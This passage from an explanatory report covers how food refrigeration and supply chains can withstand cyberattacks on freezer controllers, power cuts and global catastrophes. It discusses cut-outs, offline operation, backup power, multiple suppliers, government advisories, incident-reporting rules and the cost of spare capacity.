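The cut-out gives the most protection here, but it does nothing if the intruder only turns off the cooling. The food then warms by about half a degree an hour and would start to thaw after a day and a half, so a shop that closes for a long weekend needs the alarm as well. The cut-out in the table keeps the heaters off until someone resets it, because one that reset itself would let them come back on repeatedly. If a cut-out trips needlessly, ice builds up on the coil. Its contacts can also stick, and nobody would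 notice until an emergency. The California Department of Food and Agriculture's *Small-Food Retail Refrigeration Guide* recommends a visit from a qualified technician twice a year, which would be a good time to test the cut-out.

Attackers can also make alarms unreliable. 24x7's *5 ways health systems stop hackers attacking vaccine cold chain* describes research led by Kevin Fu of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which found that an attacker near a freezer could use electromagnetic interference to make its temperature sensor give false readings. This is unlikely to affect supermarkets, because the attacker would have to visit every shop, and an employee sleeping through an alarm call is a more likely problem.

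### Working without the internet

A freezer, a milking robot or a grain dryer can do its main job without an internet connection if its program and settings are stored on site. This protects against remote attackers, failed data links and outages of suppliers' servers. In 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started the CI Fortify initiative, which asks operators of critical infrastructure to prepare to disconnect from vendors, telecommunications and the internet, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*, and to keep running that way "for weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

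That is realistic for one freezer but much harder for a grocery chain, which needs its network to send orders from hundreds of shops. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) calls physical isolation the most effective protection, but warns that it is likely to force staff to work manually and may not be feasible for organisations with many scattered sites. An isolated shop also loses remote alarms and software updates. A one-way link is a compromise that sends temperature readings out but physically can't carry commands in. It would have stopped the attackers from changing settings over that connection, but it costs more than unplugging a cable and prevents technicians from making remote repairs.

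Some equipment depends on the internet in ways its owner discovers only during a failure. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* notes that recovery procedures can rely on licensing servers. A technician with a perfect backup may be unable to restart a machine because its software can't confirm the licence. Operators can find such problems by disconnecting equipment from the internet for a day in a quiet season.

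### Manual work that people have practised

Manual fallback works against almost any cause of failure, including flaws nobody has thought of, as long as enough people are available. CISA recommends drills as well as written plans, according to Crowell & Moring.

In the example of the city dairy that stopped for ten days, the fallback supplied 40 tonnes a day but took three days to set up, leaving the city 420 tonnes short. If practised staff could start it after one day, it would run for nine days instead of seven, and the shortfall would drop to 340 tonnes. Saving those 80 tonnes would take 40 working days a year if 20 people each practised for two days. A drill may also reveal, before a real stoppage, that the fallback delivers only 20 tonnes a day instead of 40.

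Staff at a large automated cold store could still locate the milk after a system failure if a copy of the pallet locations were saved every night on a computer that is never connected to the network. They could fetch it if forklifts can reach the racks, but no amount of practice would let them do so in stores where only robotic cranes fit between the racks.

### Power that works apart from the grid

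Generators, or solar panels with batteries and an inverter that works without the grid, protect against power cuts. They cost more than a cut-out or an alarm, but keeping food frozen takes little electricity. The walk-in freezer takes in about 7 kWh of heat a day. If its compressor removes 1.5 kWh of heat for each kWh of electricity, it uses about 5 kWh a day and needs to run for only a few hours. One mobile generator could therefore keep several such freezers cold by powering them in turn.

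The controllers also have to restart properly when power returns, without waiting for a signal from a server that may still be down. Backup power depends on fuel and regular servicing.

### Equipment from several makers

Buying from two makers protects against a flaw in one maker's products. The 1,000 sites share a controller that has a 1% chance each month of stopping them all. If half of them switch to another controller with an independent 1% risk, the chance that all sites stop together within ten years falls from 70% to about 1%. But because either controller can now fail, the chance that at least half the sites stop at some point in those ten years rises to 91%. The average number of stopped sites stays the same. The benefit is that when one controller fails, half the food still arrives and people can ration it.

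In practice, flaws in different controllers are not fully independent. Bowman (2025) reports that the security company Armis found ten flaws in two types of controller made by the refrigeration company Copeland. RWTA's *When the Temperature Says Everything is Fine…But It Isn't* lists security fixes for controllers from both Copeland and Danfoss, and the 2026 attacks hit both makes. Using a second maker also requires another set of spare parts, updates and training, which a small business may be unable to manage well. Using different makers seems more useful across a country's warehouses than inside a single shop.

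### The right and the means to repair

Tools that work offline, such as those Deere has agreed to provide, help farmers when a dealer can't come, but farmers still need parts. EU ecodesign rules in force since 2021 require makers of shop refrigerators to supply professional repairers with thermostats, circuit boards and firmware for eight years. The makers have up to 15 working days to deliver them, and the food spoils long before then.

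The number of spares needed depends on the kind of failure. If controllers fail independently at about ten of 1,000 sites each month, 20 spares will nearly always be enough for a month. A shared flaw that ruins every controller would require 1,000 spares, and they might have the same flaw. A better reserve for that case is a plain thermostat that can run many makes of freezer and keep the food frozen, although it doesn't save energy or keep records.

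### What governments ask food businesses to do

On 5 November 2026, CISA, the FBI and the US departments of health, agriculture and transportation published a fact sheet on refrigeration controllers. They ask owners to take controllers off the public internet, separate them from office networks, change default passwords, install updates, limit which devices can make changes, and keep tested backups offline. Coker (2026), in *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks*, adds that owners should retire devices that manufacturers no longer support. Little of this advice was new, since CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* had already covered internet exposure, strong passwords and separate networks for all kinds of industrial equipment.

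The agencies also ask owners to set reasonable temperature limits and to raise an alert at any deviation. IntelFusions' *US agencies warn hackers target refrigeration controllers* (2026) argues that this may matter most in practice, because it limits the damage whichever password an intruder has. That is true if the limit is in separate hardware, but if it is a setting in the same controller, an intruder with full control may be able to change it. The fact sheet also warns of attacks that hide the current temperature from operators, and an alert from the controller would be little help during such an attack.

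The advice is voluntary and has to reach many people. According to CISA's *Food and Agriculture Sector*, the American food sector is almost entirely private, with about 1.9 million farms and more than 220,000 registered plants and stores. The attacks were probably more persuasive than the advice, because Coker reports that the number of exposed controllers of the affected Danfoss and Copeland models had already fallen by 53% when the fact sheet came out.

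In *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, found on 19 November that USDA and the FDA had met five of the 16 legal requirements it checked only partly or not at all. All five concerned sharing information or preparing for emergencies. According to Beach (2026), in *GAO reports cyber threat problems at FDA and USDA*, the FDA had not met its duty to plan for food-related cyber emergencies.

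GAO's *Grocery Store Attacks Highlight a Growing Food Safety Concern* (2026) reported that the two agencies had held no exercise on a cyberattack against the food sector since 2024 and did not share threat information with CISA in real time. Both blamed a lack of staff and money. One industry group told the auditors that its main contact for help had left the agency. The health department, which includes the FDA, accepted the three recommendations GAO made to it. USDA rejected the two it received and asked GAO to remove or redirect them. The next day, ABC News' *USDA hit with cyberattack* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that an attack on USDA had affected a tool for paying farmers.

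Food-emergency exercises are cheap. The Cipher Brief's *America's Food Supply Has a Cyber Problem* describes a bill that would require USDA to hold one every year and study cyber threats every two years, for $1 million a year. But an exercise does little good if nobody fixes the problems it reveals.

### Which rules apply

American food businesses don't yet have to report cyberattacks to CISA. A 2022 law will require large operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but the requirement won't take effect until CISA issues a detailed rule. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline, and the White House was still reviewing the final version on 10 November 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Reports within 72 hours could help in cases like the refrigeration attacks, where the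 next wave came three weeks after the French one.

The rule could still exempt food businesses. The version proposed in 2024 covers them only if they are too large to count as small businesses, though that threshold can be low. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a soybean farm with $3 million in annual revenue would be too large. But in February 2026 CISA asked whether to use size as a criterion at all, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026). The proposal has no other criteria for food and agriculture, so dropping size without adding another criterion would exempt the whole sector.

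The European Union has gone further with its NIS2 directive, which covers medium-sized and large companies in food wholesaling and industrial food production. These companies must manage cyber risks, give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Farms and businesses that only run shops are mostly not covered, although a supermarket chain with its own wholesale business may be. Many EU countries were late in turning the directive into national law. A companion directive gave governments until July 2026 to name the organisations whose failure would do the most harm, including large food companies. Those organisations must then prepare for other hazards, such as disasters and pandemics.

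Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. From December 2027, new products must be secure by default and receive security updates, normally for at least five years. The 2027 rules will do little for controllers that are already installed, and food businesses often keep a controller for much longer than five years.

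Britain's main cybersecurity regulations, from 2018, cover energy, transport, health, water and digital services but leave out food. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would add data centres and IT service providers and let ministers add other sectors later. In the autumn of 2026, British food companies took thousands of controllers offline because the authorities warned them privately, though the companies had no such legal duty to act.

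### How automation can make failures safer

Software can detect faults that people miss. For example, a program that tracks how long a compressor runs could warn of a refrigerant leak days before the food gets warm. False alarms limit how useful this is. Suppose a chain has 10,000 freezers, ten develop a fault each day, and the program catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the healthy ones. Staff would get about 109 warnings a day, of which only one in 12 would be real, and they might stop checking after a few weeks.

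Automated crop monitoring can give governments weeks or months to buy grain or arrange aid before a poor harvest. Programs compare satellite images of the fields, rainfall and temperature with records from earlier years. They work best for droughts like those in their records. In a nuclear winter, soot would hide many fields from ordinary cameras, and no past season would be a useful comparison. Warning systems also need steady funding. The famine warning network FEWS NET went offline for months in 2025 after the US government froze foreign aid.

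AI can also help prove that software lacks certain errors. Anthropic announced a project of this kind in October 2026. Such a proof can show, for example, that a program never crashes with a memory error, whatever input it receives, and a computer checks every step. These proofs used to take far too much work to be practical for a freezer controller. Proving the core of one small operating system correct took 20 person-years.

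A proof covers only the stated property. A controller proven to have no memory errors would still obey an intruder who logs in with the default password and sets the temperature to 50°C, because that is a valid command. It would be more useful to prove that no sequence of commands can keep the heaters on for more than 30 minutes. That proof would do much the same job as the cut-out, but only if the clock worked and nobody replaced the software. The makers of many old controllers may no longer have the source code or may have gone out of business. The thermostat on the coil is still safer, and a manufacturer could provide both.

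### Plans for global catastrophes

A cut-out can't help if the crops fail. ALLFED's publications include a 2024 plan for food security in Argentina after an abrupt sunlight reduction. The plan is advice from researchers, and there is no sign that Argentina's government has adopted it. A country with a large surplus is still a good place to start, because its export decisions would affect people far beyond its borders.

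Such a plan mainly helps by settling questions that a government would otherwise debate while grain stocks run down. Officials need to know who can order farmers to stop feeding grain to livestock, which seed to move where, and how much food the country will keep exporting. ALLFED also recommends plans for rationing fuel and electricity after a loss of infrastructure, stocks of protective equipment for food workers, and international agreements made before a disaster. These steps cost little, but a plan that only a few officials have read may be lost when the government changes.

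Pilot plants test whether the technical assumptions hold. In 2024, the Finnish company Solar Foods opened a factory that can make up to 160 tonnes a year of protein-rich powder from bacteria fed on hydrogen. That is enough protein for roughly 6,000 people, which would make little difference in a famine. The experience of building and running the factory could be much more useful if the engineers share it and other countries can get the same tanks and controllers.

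Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *It's time to consider Global Catastrophic Food Failures*, propose studying these dangers as a single field. They define a global catastrophic food failure as a shortage that governments and companies cannot cope with. It would begin quickly, last for years and reduce the world's food supply by at least 5 to 10%. They cite forecasts that three causes each have a more than 10% chance of occurring this century: a nuclear war, a very large volcanic eruption, and the collapse of the Atlantic current that keeps Europe mild.

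If each chance were 10% and the three were independent, the chance of at least one this century would be 27%. But many nuclear wars and eruptions would not cause a food failure on this scale, so 27% overstates the chance of famine. The lower threshold is also quite close to ordinary experience. In 1988 the world's crop production fell about 5.5% below its trend without a global famine. A catastrophe would differ mainly in that the losses would continue for several years. It still makes sense to study these disasters as one field, because a plan to switch grain from animals to people would help after any of them. Several of the researchers have worked with ALLFED, which would benefit from more funding for such work.

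### Whether spare capacity costs too much

Companies can object that customers won't pay for equipment that stands idle. A cold store might hold 10,000 tonnes of frozen food worth €30 million. A backup generator with ten days' fuel would cost €1.2 million, last 20 years and need €40,000 of upkeep a year, for a total of €100,000 a year before interest. These figures, and the chances in the table, are illustrative.

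| Power cut | Chance per year | Loss without a generator | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to two days | 20% | None, because the store warms slowly | €0 |
| Four days | 0.5% | €6 million | €30,000 |
| Ten days | 0.1% | €30 million | €30,000 |

If food kept its usual price, the generator would save €60,000 a year on average, which supports the objection. But a ten-day power cut would probably affect every cold store in the region, and food would then be worth far more. If it were worth ten times as much, the last row would rise to €300,000 and the total to €330,000, over three times the cost of the generator.

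Whether the generator is worth buying depends almost entirely on how often the rarest event, a ten-day power cut, happens. At normal food prices, the generator pays for itself if such a cut happens more than about once in 430 years. At ten times those prices, once in 4,300 years is enough. No country has had an electricity grid for even 200 years, so experience can't show whether a region's risk is above either threshold.

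The same reasoning can be misused to justify almost any expense by multiplying a tiny probability by a large enough disaster, so it is better to compare measures with each other than to trust a single total. A cut-out on a freezer is an easy choice because it also prevents some losses in ordinary years. The generator is harder to justify to shareholders because the company would get only part of the benefit. In a crisis the government might cap prices, and many hungry people couldn't pay ten times the usual price anyway. Insurance would repay the company for the spoiled stock, but it wouldn't replace the food.

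This is an argument for public money or a legal requirement that applies to all competitors. If the store replaces its stock 12 times a year, the generator adds less than a tenth of a cent to the cost of each kilogram. The objection is much stronger for a second dairy kept idle, which would cost a city nearly as much as the first. An agreement with a dairy in another region, or an old pasteuriser that staff start up twice a year, is probably a better use of the money.
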